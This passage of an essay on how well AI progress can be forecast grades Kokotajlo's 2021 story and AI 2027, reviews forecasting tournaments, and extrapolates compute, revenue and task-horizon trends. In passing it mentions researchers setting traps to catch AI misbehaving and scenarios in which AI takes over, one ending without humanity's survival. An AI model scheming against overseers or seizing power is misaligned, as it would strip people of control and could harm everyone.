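Even whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold for AI-driven progress is partly a matter of judgment. The company's safety policy sets this threshold at about twice the earlier pace of progress, and it applies if the company either observes or expects that pace. In early November, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra thought it had already crossed it. In an amended filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had now met the threshold. It based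 this on its overall pace and the models it expected to build, not on what it had seen current models do. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed a related early-warning threshold, though it agrees that they posed little risk of catastrophe.

Better measurements might narrow these disagreements, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that they are becoming harder to make. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but a forecast for 2035 has to cover eight more years after that. Even if the pace stayed constant from now on, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 means the nine years to the end of 2035 could bring anything from 12 to 27 years' worth of progress.

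### When the destination is easier to forecast

This supports Besiroglu's view that acceleration makes the next ten years harder to forecast than ten ordinary ones. People will have to deal with more new technologies in the same time, and each will affect how they respond to the next. A small error about 2028 may therefore make a scenario badly wrong by 2031.

But a fast takeoff can also make some outcomes easier to predict than the events leading to them, just as a chess spectator can predict that a grandmaster will beat a beginner without being able to predict the moves. In the feedback table, without feedback, a target 30 years' worth of progress away takes twenty years longer to reach than one 10 years' worth away. If each year's worth of progress makes research 20 percent faster, it takes only one year longer. A forecaster who is sure that feedback is this strong can expect superintelligence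 well before 2045 without knowing how much more progress it requires.

Few forecasters can be that sure. Someone who thinks strong and weak feedback are equally likely has to give equal weight to two very different versions of 2045. Even a forecaster who was certain of a fast takeoff could be sure only of convergent outcomes, the ones that nearly every fast path leads to. In *AI 2027*, for example, superintelligence exists by 2030 in both endings, but humanity survives in only one.

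## How accurate have long-range forecasts been?

Kokotajlo's 2021 story is the oldest detailed AI scenario that anyone has graded, and it covered only five years. In other fields, researchers have scored forecasts that looked twenty or more years ahead, but these were mostly about slower or better understood kinds of change.

### Kokotajlo's 2021 story

Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like* fifteen months before ChatGPT came out. Scott Alexander later wrote on Astral Codex Ten that he "got it all right", then immediately listed exceptions. Two other people have checked the story more thoroughly. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) scores 35 claims about 2022 to 2024, and Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, went through the whole story with Kokotajlo himself. These are the main claims:

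| Year in the story | Claim | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Companies turn their models into chatbots that are fun but erratic | Right |
| 2023 | Revenue is high enough to repay training costs within about a year | Right |
| 2024 | The US and China fight over chips, with export controls | Right, but the controls came in 2022 |
| 2024 | The largest training run uses about 5 × 10²⁵ operations | Close: Grok-2 used about 3 × 10²⁵ |
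| 2024 | The chip shortage eases as new factories open | Wrong: factories ran late and the shortage got worse |
| 2024 | The hype fades and chatbots stop gaining users quickly | Wrong |
| 2025 | Developers care less about size and let models work longer before answering | Right |
| 2025 | AI matches human experts at the board game Diplomacy | Three years too late |
| 2025 | Researchers set traps to catch AI misbehaving, then argue about the results | Right |
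| 2026 | AI assistants finally do serious work | Right |
| 2026 | Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots regularly | Too low, by Kokotajlo's own account |
| 2026 | Propaganda and censorship split the internet into separate territories | Mostly wrong |
| 2026 | People make friends with AIs that play video games with them | Mostly wrong |

Kokotajlo was most accurate about the order in which the technology would develop. Companies turned text predictors into chatbots, then had them write notes to themselves while working on a problem, and then combined several into teams that checked one another's work. He told Collier that he had kept asking what the obvious next step was, and that he was lucky to get so many of the years right.

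He was less accurate about causes. He expected assistants to develop from game-playing AI, with language models practicing on Diplomacy and video games. Developers trained them on coding, math and web research instead. He also hadn't considered how expensive it is for a model to process streaming video, which makes a game-playing companion a poor business. An investor who believed his forecast could have lost money on a game studio, even though he was right that assistants would arrive by 2026.

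The worst errors were about society. In the story, the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Putin each rule a part of the internet, and a "Christian Coalition" runs its own email and payment systems. Collier thinks AI has affected public debate much less than the story predicted, and Kokotajlo mostly agrees. In 2021, many technology companies seemed to be using moderation to favor the left, and he assumed they would continue with better tools, but several soon stopped or changed sides. He still thinks AI propaganda could be as common as he predicted without anyone noticing, because people who run bot farms don't publish their results.

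A claim is too vague to grade if nobody can tell after five years whether it came true. "The hype is building" is one such claim, though the 2025 evaluation scored it. Kokotajlo also predicted that in 2023 self-driving cars wouldn't seem to be coming "anytime soon". Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo's cars were giving more than half a million rides a week, but people can disagree about whether three years counts as soon.

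The evaluator judged 19 of the 35 claims right, 9 ambiguous or partly right, and 7 wrong. The share that was fully right fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 5 of 10 for 2023 and 7 of 16 for 2024. This decline may not mean that accuracy fell as the forecasts reached further ahead, because with so few claims, chance alone would produce a gap at least that big between 2022 and 2024 about one time in nine. The evaluator also rated each claim from 1 to 5 for how surprising it had been in 2021. Every wrong claim scored at least 3, so Kokotajlo was wrong only on claims that went beyond what most experts already believed.

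The evaluation took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition. Its author changed several scores after showing them to Lifland, Kokotajlo's co-author on *AI 2027*. Graders can also disagree about what happened. Kokotajlo predicted that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models. The evaluation lists this among his most impressive predictions, while Collier counts it as a miss.

### How fast is *AI 2027* coming true?

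Kokotajlo and his co-authors put more numbers into *AI 2027*, which makes it easier to grade. In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that the world was moving at about 65 percent of the story's pace. At that pace, an event set 21 months after publication would happen after about 32 months (21 ÷ 0.65), and the takeoff that fills 2027 in the story would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly, which moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

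The 65 percent is an average of measures that moved at very different speeds:

| Measure | *AI 2027* | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue in late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start over American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

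The best coding score was 72 percent when the story came out, so it rose by only about a fifth as much as predicted. Revenue grew slightly faster than predicted. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives 75 percent, but the group preferred to average within each category first because seven of the predictions are about computing power. For the task time horizon, the grade depends on which forecast is used. Progress was slightly ahead of a typical run of the group's model, but only 66 percent as fast as the curve in its published graph, which contained an error.

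The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the 65 percent mostly reflects measures such as benchmark scores and data center construction, which aren't direct evidence of what AI can do in the real world. The scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research, and AI Futures Project's own grade on that measure was just 17 percent. The group replied that this grade was arguably too harsh. It had assumed that AI was already making researchers noticeably faster in early 2025, but lowered that estimate after a randomized trial by METR found that AI tools made open-source developers slower. Its estimate of the speedup at the end of 2025 was about what it had originally assumed for the start of the year.

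So the group had misjudged the present as well as the future. That is still a forecasting error, and it means later dates for everything that depends on the speed-up, but it doesn't show that the speed-up was growing slowly.

In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* raised the overall grade to between 70 and 90 percent. The group had by then dropped its mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the poor one about coding, which may explain some of the improvement. It had also dropped some predictions about computing power that had mostly been on pace, so the net effect of these changes could have been to raise or lower the grade. The group's biggest error was about how much the public would care about AI. The survey it had chosen to measure this showed no change, and the group now wonders whether it should have picked another. Perhaps it should have, since AI is plainly a bigger topic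 than it was, but forecasters who can replace a measure after seeing the result can always avoid being marked wrong.

The verbal predictions also did well, although some were easy. The story describes assistants that offer to order a burrito and struggle to find many users, which is roughly what happened in 2025. It also explains how companies write a specification for their model's behavior and train the model to follow it, which the group concedes was already true at publication. The political predictions again did worse. In the chapter on mid-2026, titled "China Wakes Up", the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and prioritizes getting chips for them. The group thinks it would have heard if that had happened. But the same chapter puts China's models about six months behind the best American ones, which the group considers basically right.

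Later events have been closer to what *AI 2027* predicted. It forecast that in 2026 the leading company would reach $55 billion in annualized revenue and a valuation of $2.5 trillion. Fortune put OpenAI's annualized revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, and share prices reported by Fortune and the Associated Press imply that Anthropic was worth roughly $2.2 trillion in early December. *AI 2027* also predicted that AI would make software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of the year. Lifland and colleagues estimated a 1.7-fold speed-up of overall AI progress for November. That isn't quite the same quantity, but few people would have expected such a speed-up from a grade of 17 percent in February.

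Progress at three-quarters of the story's speed shouldn't count against the group, because Alexander suggested at publication that there was about an 80% chance events would move more slowly than in the story. But these grades cover only the part of the story before AI takes over the research, so they can't show whether the takeoff will resemble the one in the story.

### Three forecasters in 2023

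In *AI Timelines*, from November 2023, Cotra, Kokotajlo and colleagues debated when AI would be able to do 99 percent of the jobs that were then fully remote, whether or not it had actually been deployed to replace the workers. Kokotajlo's median forecast was 4 years away (around 2027), Cotra's was 13 years (around 2036) and Erdil's was 40 years (around 2063).

None of those dates has passed. Kokotajlo gave such an AI an even chance of arriving by the end of 2027, so if it hasn't arrived by then, that will be only weak evidence against his forecast. Each forecaster's expectations for the years before their date are more informative.

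In Erdil's median scenario, AI wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) within perhaps five years, and a leading laboratory earns about $30 billion a year within ten. He thought AI would then be valuable but not transformative, like today's technology industry. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, after less than two years, and OpenAI passed $30 billion a year after about three. Erdil later agreed that progress had been faster than he expected and cut his forecast from 40 years to 30. He didn't cut it further because AI's ability to stay coherent over long tasks had improved only about as fast as he had predicted. By April 2025, when he spoke to Patel, his date was around 2045. In 2026, he placed actual progress at about the 75th to 80th percentile of what he had imagined in 2023. By that reckoning he wasn't badly wrong, since an outcome at least that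 fast should occur in about one of every four or five forecasts.

About a year after the debate, Cotra found that AI was improving at tasks that take a few hours almost twice as fast as she had expected. But she had also expected to have an assistant good enough to book her flights before AI could do hour-long coding tasks. Although she still didn't have one, she shortened her timeline substantially.

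Kokotajlo also offered the other two a story in six stages and asked how much each stage would change their minds. He wasn't predicting it, since his own median for AGI was about a year later. They each gave the probability of AGI by 2027 that they would hold if the story had come true up to that point:

| Stage, with its date in the story | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before anything happens | 50% | 20% | 6% |
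| A better model than GPT-4 can use a mouse and keyboard (early 2024) | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| It becomes a popular general assistant (mid-2024) | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| A bigger model plays some new games decently on the first try (early 2025) | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| Millions treat AI as a coworker, and it keeps learning from them (mid-2025) | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| AI does basically all the research at its company (early 2026) | 95% | 87% | 95% |
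| Superintelligent AGI exists (mid-2026) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The table shows where Erdil and Cotra disagreed. Erdil's probability of AGI hardly rises until AI is doing the research by itself. He is then almost certain, because he couldn't imagine an AI running a laboratory without already being AGI. Cotra could imagine such an AI, so her probability rises more gradually.

This didn't settle the argument very well, even though everyone had committed in advance to what would persuade them. In 2026, Kokotajlo thought the world had roughly reached the stage with millions of AI coworkers, although models still weren't learning continually from their users. Someone pointed out that all three seemed less confident in AGI than they had promised to be by then. Erdil couldn't remember how he had interpreted that stage but supposed he had pictured something more impressive. He had warned during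 the debate that the stages were too vague to judge.

One commenter found that the story fits fairly well if every date is moved to 1.7 times its original distance from November 2023. With that adjustment, the AI coworkers arrive at the end of 2026, AI does nearly all the research by autumn 2027, and superintelligence comes in mid-2028. In the debate, Cotra and Erdil thought a forecaster should allow for unexpected trouble by multiplying the expected time, while Kokotajlo preferred to add about three years. He argued that people underestimate delays when they imagine a series of steps, but not when they extend a measured trend. So far, both of his stepwise AI stories, this one and *AI 2027*, have predicted events somewhat too early. But the popular assistant and the game-playing model were each about nine months late, and two delays are too few to show whether forecasters should multiply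 the expected time or add to it.

### What forecasting tournaments found

In a forecasting tournament, many people answer the same precise questions, which avoids most of the problems with vague stories. The largest one on AI with results so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Its 169 participants included 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, and 80 experts, mostly on AI, nuclear weapons, biology or climate. They made forecasts alone, then worked in teams and tried to persuade one another.

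The institute scored the early questions in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). On AI, participants had given low probabilities to what actually happened by mid-2025:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI reaches gold-medal standard at the IMO by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
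| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The superforecasters' median date for the gold medal was 2035 and the experts' was 2030. So good forecasters, with time to discuss the question, were wrong by five to ten years about something that happened three years after their forecasts. The four results are closer to one large error than to four separate ones, because anyone who underestimated language models in general would have missed them all.

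Forecasters have overestimated AI progress as well as underestimated it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyzes a survey by the website AI Digest. Participants, who had learned that benchmark scores rise quickly, predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would reach 88 percent by the end of 2025. It reached 81 percent. But they underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two.

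Forecasts about a single capability can still fail within months. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) checks ten predictions about what AI would still be unable to do at the end of 2026. One of the less confident predictions, at 80 percent, was that AI would not play a video game such as Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old. It seemed to have failed by August, after an AI finished one of the Pokémon games in about 50 hours.

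The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys experts and superforecasters about AI. Its long-range accuracy can't be scored yet, because many of its questions run to 2030 or 2040. LEAP's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports that within nine months of first being asked, both groups had raised their expectations of AI's impact by 2040. One revision proves little, but people who use evidence well should be about as likely to revise upward as downward. If LEAP's panelists keep raising their estimates, readers can infer before 2040 that the earlier ones were probably too low.

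### Twenty years ahead in other fields

In 1967 Herman Kahn, who had told critics that his scenarios weren't predictions, published explicit predictions with Anthony Wiener. Their book *The Year 2000* listed a hundred technical innovations they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. These included two-way pocket phones and home computers that communicate with the outside world, but also individual flying platforms, programmed dreams and artificial moons to light large areas at night.

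Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us about the Future?*, had a panel judge the whole list. Fewer than half of the innovations had arrived on time, a poor result for events called very likely, which most people would take to mean a probability of at least 80 percent. About 80 percent of the forecasts on computers and communications were right, compared with fewer than half in every other field. Albright attributes the difference to long, steady trends of rising capability and falling cost in computing. Kahn and Wiener could see such a trend in 1967 and ask what it would make affordable, but they had no similar trend to use in forecasting artificial moons.

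Military forecasts show the same split. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports how experts scored predictions that various forecasters made in the 1990s about weapons and equipment in 2020. Overall accuracy was high, but forecasts about gathering and processing information did significantly better than those about technologies with physical effects, such as new weapons. One reason for the high overall accuracy may be that armed forces take decades to develop and replace equipment, so much of what they would use in 2020 was already being designed when the forecasts were made.

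Forecasts about computing did comparatively well in these studies, and AI is a kind of computing. But the successful ones predicted that machines would get cheaper and more capable, and identified uses for them. The best-known early forecast about AGI failed. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Computers were far more powerful by 1985, but nobody had a trend that showed how much computing power such a machine would need, or what else it would require.

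Political forecasts are harder to score, because over long periods most things people worry about don't happen. Suppose each of 100 borders has a 1 percent chance of changing in any year. The chance that a given border stays the same for 25 years is 0.99²⁵, or about 78 percent, so a forecaster who knows nothing and always answers "no change" will be right on about 78 of the 100. A high hit rate means little until someone compares it with a simple rule like this one, or with the forecasts of people who know less about the subject.

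*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) compares forecasts by topic specialists and generalists. In 1988 and 1997, experts of both kinds estimated the chances that countries would acquire nuclear weapons or that borders would change within 5, 10 and 25 years. The specialists did better than the generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders.

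A likely explanation is that a nuclear program takes many years and leaves traces that specialists can interpret, such as reactors, enrichment plants and foreign suppliers. Borders can stay fixed for decades and then change within months when a state collapses, as the Soviet Union did three years after the first forecasts. Accuracy also fell faster over longer periods on the topic where specialists had no advantage even in short-term forecasts. This suggests a practical check for AI forecasts. If specialists can't beat informed outsiders over two or three years, there is little reason to trust them over twenty. In the 2022 tournament, the experts barely passed this check on AI benchmark scores, because their forecasts were wrong but less so than the superforecasters'.

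After 25 years, Tetlock and colleagues still had few events to score. When they considered how slightly different histories would have changed their results, they found that the specialists' advantage would have grown if Iran had obtained a nuclear weapon before 2022, and disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. A single event can therefore determine which forecasters seem more accurate. This is an even bigger problem for forecasts about superintelligence, where there may only ever be one event to score.

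### Why a good record can mislead

People usually notice successful forecasters after the fact, so some impressive records will be due to luck. If 1,000 people predict the future of AI and each has a 1 in 200 chance of an impressive record by luck alone, about five will have one. A reader looking for an example of a very long forecast about AGI can pick Simon, who was wrong, or Shane Legg, a founder of DeepMind, who may turn out to be right. According to Kokotajlo, Legg was already predicting in the 2000s that AGI would arrive in the late 2020s. Kokotajlo thinks cautious forecasters have done worse than bold ones over the past decade, but he also mentions people at OpenAI and Anthropic, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, who expected AGI to have arrived by now.

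Luck of this kind explains less of Kokotajlo's success. Very few people published a year-by-year story about AI in 2021, so his wasn't the one success among hundreds of failures. He wrote it for a workshop on such stories, and grading all the stories from that workshop would be a good test of how much luck mattered.

A more serious doubt is whether the accuracy came from the storytelling. Thane (2025), discussing *AI 2027*, asks whether the best-informed people of 2021 would have found Kokotajlo's story a slightly boring default, as many now find *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had extended trends in model size from work by Cotra and others. If many well-informed people expected roughly the same thing, his record is evidence for their shared view and the trends behind it, and weaker evidence for storytelling as a way to forecast.

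Scoring rules matter too. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own one-year predictions and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The same kind of choice affects the 35 claims from Kokotajlo's story:

| How partial hits count | State of AI Report, one year ahead | Kokotajlo's story, one to three years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| As misses | 48% | 54% |
| As half a hit | 57% | 67% |
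| Left out | 59% | 73% |

The claims in the two columns differ in difficulty and precision, so comparing the columns doesn't show who forecasts better. The evaluation of Kokotajlo's story compares him with the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov, using a scoring method that the research group Arb had applied to Asimov. Kokotajlo averaged 1.43 out of 2 for correctness and Asimov 0.82. The evaluation's own table of right, partial and wrong claims implies an average closer to 1.34 for Kokotajlo. Asimov was also predicting 36 years ahead on average, and the comparison is somewhat unfair according to the evaluation itself.

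Unfinished forecasts can be made to look more accurate in a similar way. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that predicted AGI by 2027. Of eight major predictions, it finds three on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to grade. An admirer could leave out the last four and report three out of four, while a critic could count all eight and report three out of eight. The predictions that are on track could also still turn out wrong. However, the scorecard states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict, and the others should do the same.

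Even a fairly graded record of five-year forecasts is little evidence of how accurate twenty-year forecasts will be, because the later years depend on different things. Kokotajlo thinks *AI 2027* was easier to write than his 2021 story because it covered fewer years, but harder because it goes through more changes in the technology, including AI that learns continually, entirely new designs and an intelligence explosion. He told Collier that his earlier success should raise her confidence in him by an amount that was "certainly not zero, but not infinite either". In the 2022 tournament, participants who did better on the questions that have been settled didn't hold systematically different views about the long-run risk from AI, so their scores don't help us decide whose view of that risk to believe.

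The 2021 story also stopped just before its most extreme claims. In a later comment on *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo said that AI takes over in his unfinished draft for 2027, and that he expected a singularity, with technology advancing almost without limit, between 2027 and 2029. He had found the takeover confusing to write about and wanted to publish the rest first. He suspected that many readers who thought AGI was more than twenty years away had found the published years reasonable without noticing what they led to. One reader, who expected AGI in the mid-2030s, then gave a 0.0001 percent chance to one part of this forecast, that machines would surround the sun to collect its energy within eight years.

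## Which measured trends can be extended, and how far?

Kahn and Wiener's best forecasts in 1967 extended a trend in computing that had already lasted for years. Trend extrapolation means measuring how fast something has changed and assuming it will keep changing at about the same rate. It doesn't need a story about who will cause the change. Researchers can measure its errors with a backtest, which applies the method to old data and compares the forecasts with what happened next.

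### How fast the error grows

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested a forecasting method on the past costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, polystyrene and Japanese beer. For every possible starting year, they calculated the average yearly change in cost over the previous five years and extended it by up to 20 years. This gave them 6,391 forecasts.

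Their model is a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of the cost moves by a constant amount plus a random shock, and the next year starts from wherever that leaves it, so a technology doesn't make up for a bad year later. Forecasts go wrong because the shocks accumulate, and because the forecaster knows only the average rate in a limited record, not the true one. If s is the size of a typical yearly shock, t is the number of years ahead and m is the number of years of data, the variance of the forecast (its average squared error) is

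s²(t + t²/m)

Inside the brackets, the t term comes from the accumulating shocks and the t²/m term comes from using the wrong rate. The t²/m term grows faster because the error in the rate repeats every year. The typical error is the square root of the whole expression, so for a forecast nine years ahead from five years of data, it is s × √(9 + 81/5), or 5.0 times s.

| Forecast for the end of | Years ahead | Typical error with 5 years of data | Typical error with 50 years of data |
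|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 4 | 2.7 × s | 2.1 × s |
| 2035 | 9 | 5.0 × s | 3.3 × s |
| 2045 | 19 | 9.5 × s | 5.1 × s |

A record ten times as long reduces the error modestly for 2030 but nearly halves it for 2045. The two error terms are equal when the forecast horizon, t, equals the length of the record, m. Beyond that point, uncertainty about the true rate adds more error than the other term, so a reasonable rule of thumb is to extend a trend no further forward than the record goes back.

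These errors are in logarithms, so they correspond to factors in price. For solar panels, s is about 0.15, so a typical price forecast based on five years of data would be wrong by a factor of 2.1 after nine years and 4.2 after nineteen.

In the backtest, errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the model predicts, but squared errors were about twice as large. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to the tendency of good years to follow good years and bad years to follow bad years, so that the shocks cancel out less. Estimating s from only m years of data multiplies the squared error by a further (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is 2 for five years and close to 1 for fifty. With a five-year record, typical errors are therefore roughly double those in the table.

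The choice of technologies also makes the method look better in the backtest than it would in practice. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement over their whole record, including nuclear electricity and crude oil. That makes sense in a study of improving technologies, but a forecaster in 1960 couldn't have known that nuclear power would be one of the 13. Even among the other 53, progress over the longest horizons was slightly slower than forecast.

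A second trend can be a weak check on the first. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) compared Moore's law, in which cost falls steadily over time, with Wright's law, in which it falls as total production rises. The two laws gave almost equally accurate forecasts, because production tends to grow exponentially. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one is wrong, the other is usually wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount.

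### What could break AI's trends

AI's trends are faster than most of those 53 and have shorter records, and both make forecasts less reliable. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster are also more volatile. On average, the volatility s was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement, measured in logarithms.

AI chips show what this implies. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), their performance per dollar has grown by 49 percent a year since 2023. That is a logarithmic rate of 0.40, which suggests an s of about 0.32. With three years of data, the simple formula gives these forecasts, and the ranges are probably too narrow for the reasons above:

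| End of | Performance per dollar if the trend continues | One typical error either way |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 5 times today's | 1.8 to 13 times |
| 2035 | 36 times | 5 to 250 times |
| 2045 | About 1,950 times | 43 to 88,000 times |

The improvement has also come in spurts. Performance per dollar was nearly flat through mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A forecaster who extended the trend in mid-2024 would have predicted very little further improvement.

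The next table covers the main trends in AI. The figures come from Epoch AI, except those for time horizons and revenue. The dates when trends might break are rough estimates, explained below.

| What is growing | Latest rate | Length of record | What could break the trend, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used to train leading language models | 5-fold a year | 6 years | Limits on run length, around 2027; chips and money, around 2030 |
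| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.49-fold a year | 3 years | A delay between chip generations, in any year |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold a year | Under 3 years | Chip factories, power or money, around 2030 |
| Power of the largest data centers | Now approaching 1 gigawatt | No steady rate yet | Electricity supply, early 2030s |
| Task time horizon | Doubles every 3.6 months | 7 years, at varying rates | Too few long tasks to test, already |
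| Epoch Capabilities Index | 14 points a year | 2 years | Too few hard benchmarks, within a few years |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue | 2.5-fold in the past year | 1 year at this rate | Size of the market, by 2033 |

Training compute has the best record. Epoch AI finds that it has grown 4.4-fold a year across AI models since 2010, mostly because developers spent more. Sarma and colleagues think such trends are useful for prediction, since they follow from the economics of hardware and the decisions of investors with their own money at stake. For language models, Epoch AI gives the annual growth rate a 90 percent range of four- to sixfold. Projections from the two ends of that range differ by a factor of 5 at the end of 2030 and 38 at the end of 2035.

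But fivefold annual growth in training compute can't last that long without a drastic change in the economy. Part of that growth came from longer training runs, whose length has grown 1.4-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, because a run that starts later can use better chips and methods and overtake a longer one that started earlier. It expects developers to reach this limit around 2027, with a range of 2025 to 2029. If run length then stops growing and nothing replaces it, fivefold growth becomes 3.6-fold (5 ÷ 1.4). By the end of 2035, training runs would use about one-twentieth of the compute that the old trend implies.

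Developers could use more chips instead, but the world's supply grows only 2.5-fold a year. A developer that made up the whole difference with chips would have to double its share of the supply every year. A developer that started with a tenth of the supply would need all of it by the spring of 2030. Epoch AI also expects that the top laboratories may hold a much larger share within a few years, after which they can grow only about as fast as total production.

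Money becomes a limit at about the same time. Training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year. If the largest run costs $1 billion at the end of 2026, then on trend the largest run will cost $150 billion at the end of 2030 and $79 trillion at the end of 2035, roughly two-thirds of current annual world output. Either spending growth slows well before 2035 or AI will have made the economy much larger by then.

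OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from about $20 billion in late 2025 to about $50 billion in November 2026. At that growth rate, it would reach $20 trillion in mid-2033 and pass $190 trillion at the end of 2035. Erdil estimates that the world's employers pay $20 trillion for all remote work. Fortune, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue had hardly changed in the two months to the end of November, though OpenAI said it was growing rapidly.

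Electricity limits a single site more than it limits the industry. One gigawatt can power roughly a million American homes. If the largest site's power demand doubled every year, it would reach 16 gigawatts at the end of 2030 and 512 at the end of 2035, about as much as the United States uses now. Companies can spread a training run across several sites, but they still need enough power in total.

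A shortage of data could limit AI's abilities even if computing power kept growing. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that developers would use up the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. Developers have partly avoided this limit with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from its successes. This works best in coding and math, where a computer can check the answer.

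If AI keeps speeding up AI research, as METR found at Anthropic, AI's abilities could improve faster than these past trends, even while spending on chips slows down.

### Data centers already under construction

Some of these quantities are easier to forecast for the next few years than past growth alone would suggest. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data center takes about 2.1 years to build, so almost every one that will be running at the end of 2028 must already be under construction or about to start. A forecaster can count these sites and allow for delays.

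The largest data center Epoch AI knows of is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which has as much computing power as 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to have the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. This forecast is about a particular building with a construction schedule, so evidence of delays should appear months in advance.

These projects are like the monsoon rain in Wack's example, which has already fallen upstream, except that investors can still cancel half-built data centers. Lead times are therefore a better guide to the most capacity that could exist by a given date than to how much will exist.

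Computing capacity at the end of 2030 depends on projects that companies can start as late as November 2028. For capacity at the end of 2035, they can wait until late 2033, when they will know whether today's data centers made money. Forecasting capacity in 2035 therefore mostly means predicting what investors will believe in the early 2030s. Faster construction would let companies decide even later, which would shorten the period that can be predicted.

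### When a number outlives its meaning

A gigawatt will mean the same in 2045 as it does now. Measures of what AI can do don't have this advantage.

In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to Epoch AI's newsletter. The highest score had been rising by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. A straight line at that rate reaches about 300 at the end of 2035. A forecast that far ahead, based on only two years of data, would typically be off by seven times the usual random variation in one year's gain. Models that don't reason step by step have improved by only 6 points a year. If the highest score rose at that rate instead, it would reach about 229.

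Even if the line is exactly right, a forecast that the index will reach 300 doesn't help a hospital or a finance ministry prepare, because nothing yet shows what a system with that score could do. People can interpret a score of 174 by looking up which benchmarks the model passes and trying it on their own work. A system at 300 would presumably get nearly everything right on today's benchmarks, but so might one at 250, and nobody has written the problems that would separate them. Researchers can keep the index rising by adding harder benchmarks, but a forecaster in 2026 can't know what those benchmarks will contain.

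Task time horizons seem more meaningful because they are in hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives three doubling times for essentially the same series, depending on where the measurement starts. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that leading models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. Starting from 40 hours in December 2026, and counting 2,000 hours in a working year, the three rates imply that AI could complete tasks of these lengths:

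| Start of the trend | Doubling time | End of 2030 | End of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.5 years of work | 2,200 years |
| 2023 | 131 days | 46 years | 710,000 years |
| 2024 | 89 days | 1,700 years | 2.6 billion years |

Nobody could time a person on a task that takes 46 years, or on one that takes longer than complex life has existed. METR counts only work that can't be trivially split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour problems don't make a thousand-hour task. It isn't clear that any task in the last column exists. The projected task lengths stop being useful somewhere between month-long and career-long tasks, and on the faster trends that happens before 2030.

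Time horizons are already difficult to measure. In January 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks METR then had. Its November update added much longer tasks. Small choices in the analysis also affect the results more as models pass most of the tasks. METR (2026) corrected a mistake that had inflated horizons more for recent models than for earlier ones, which lowered some recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent.

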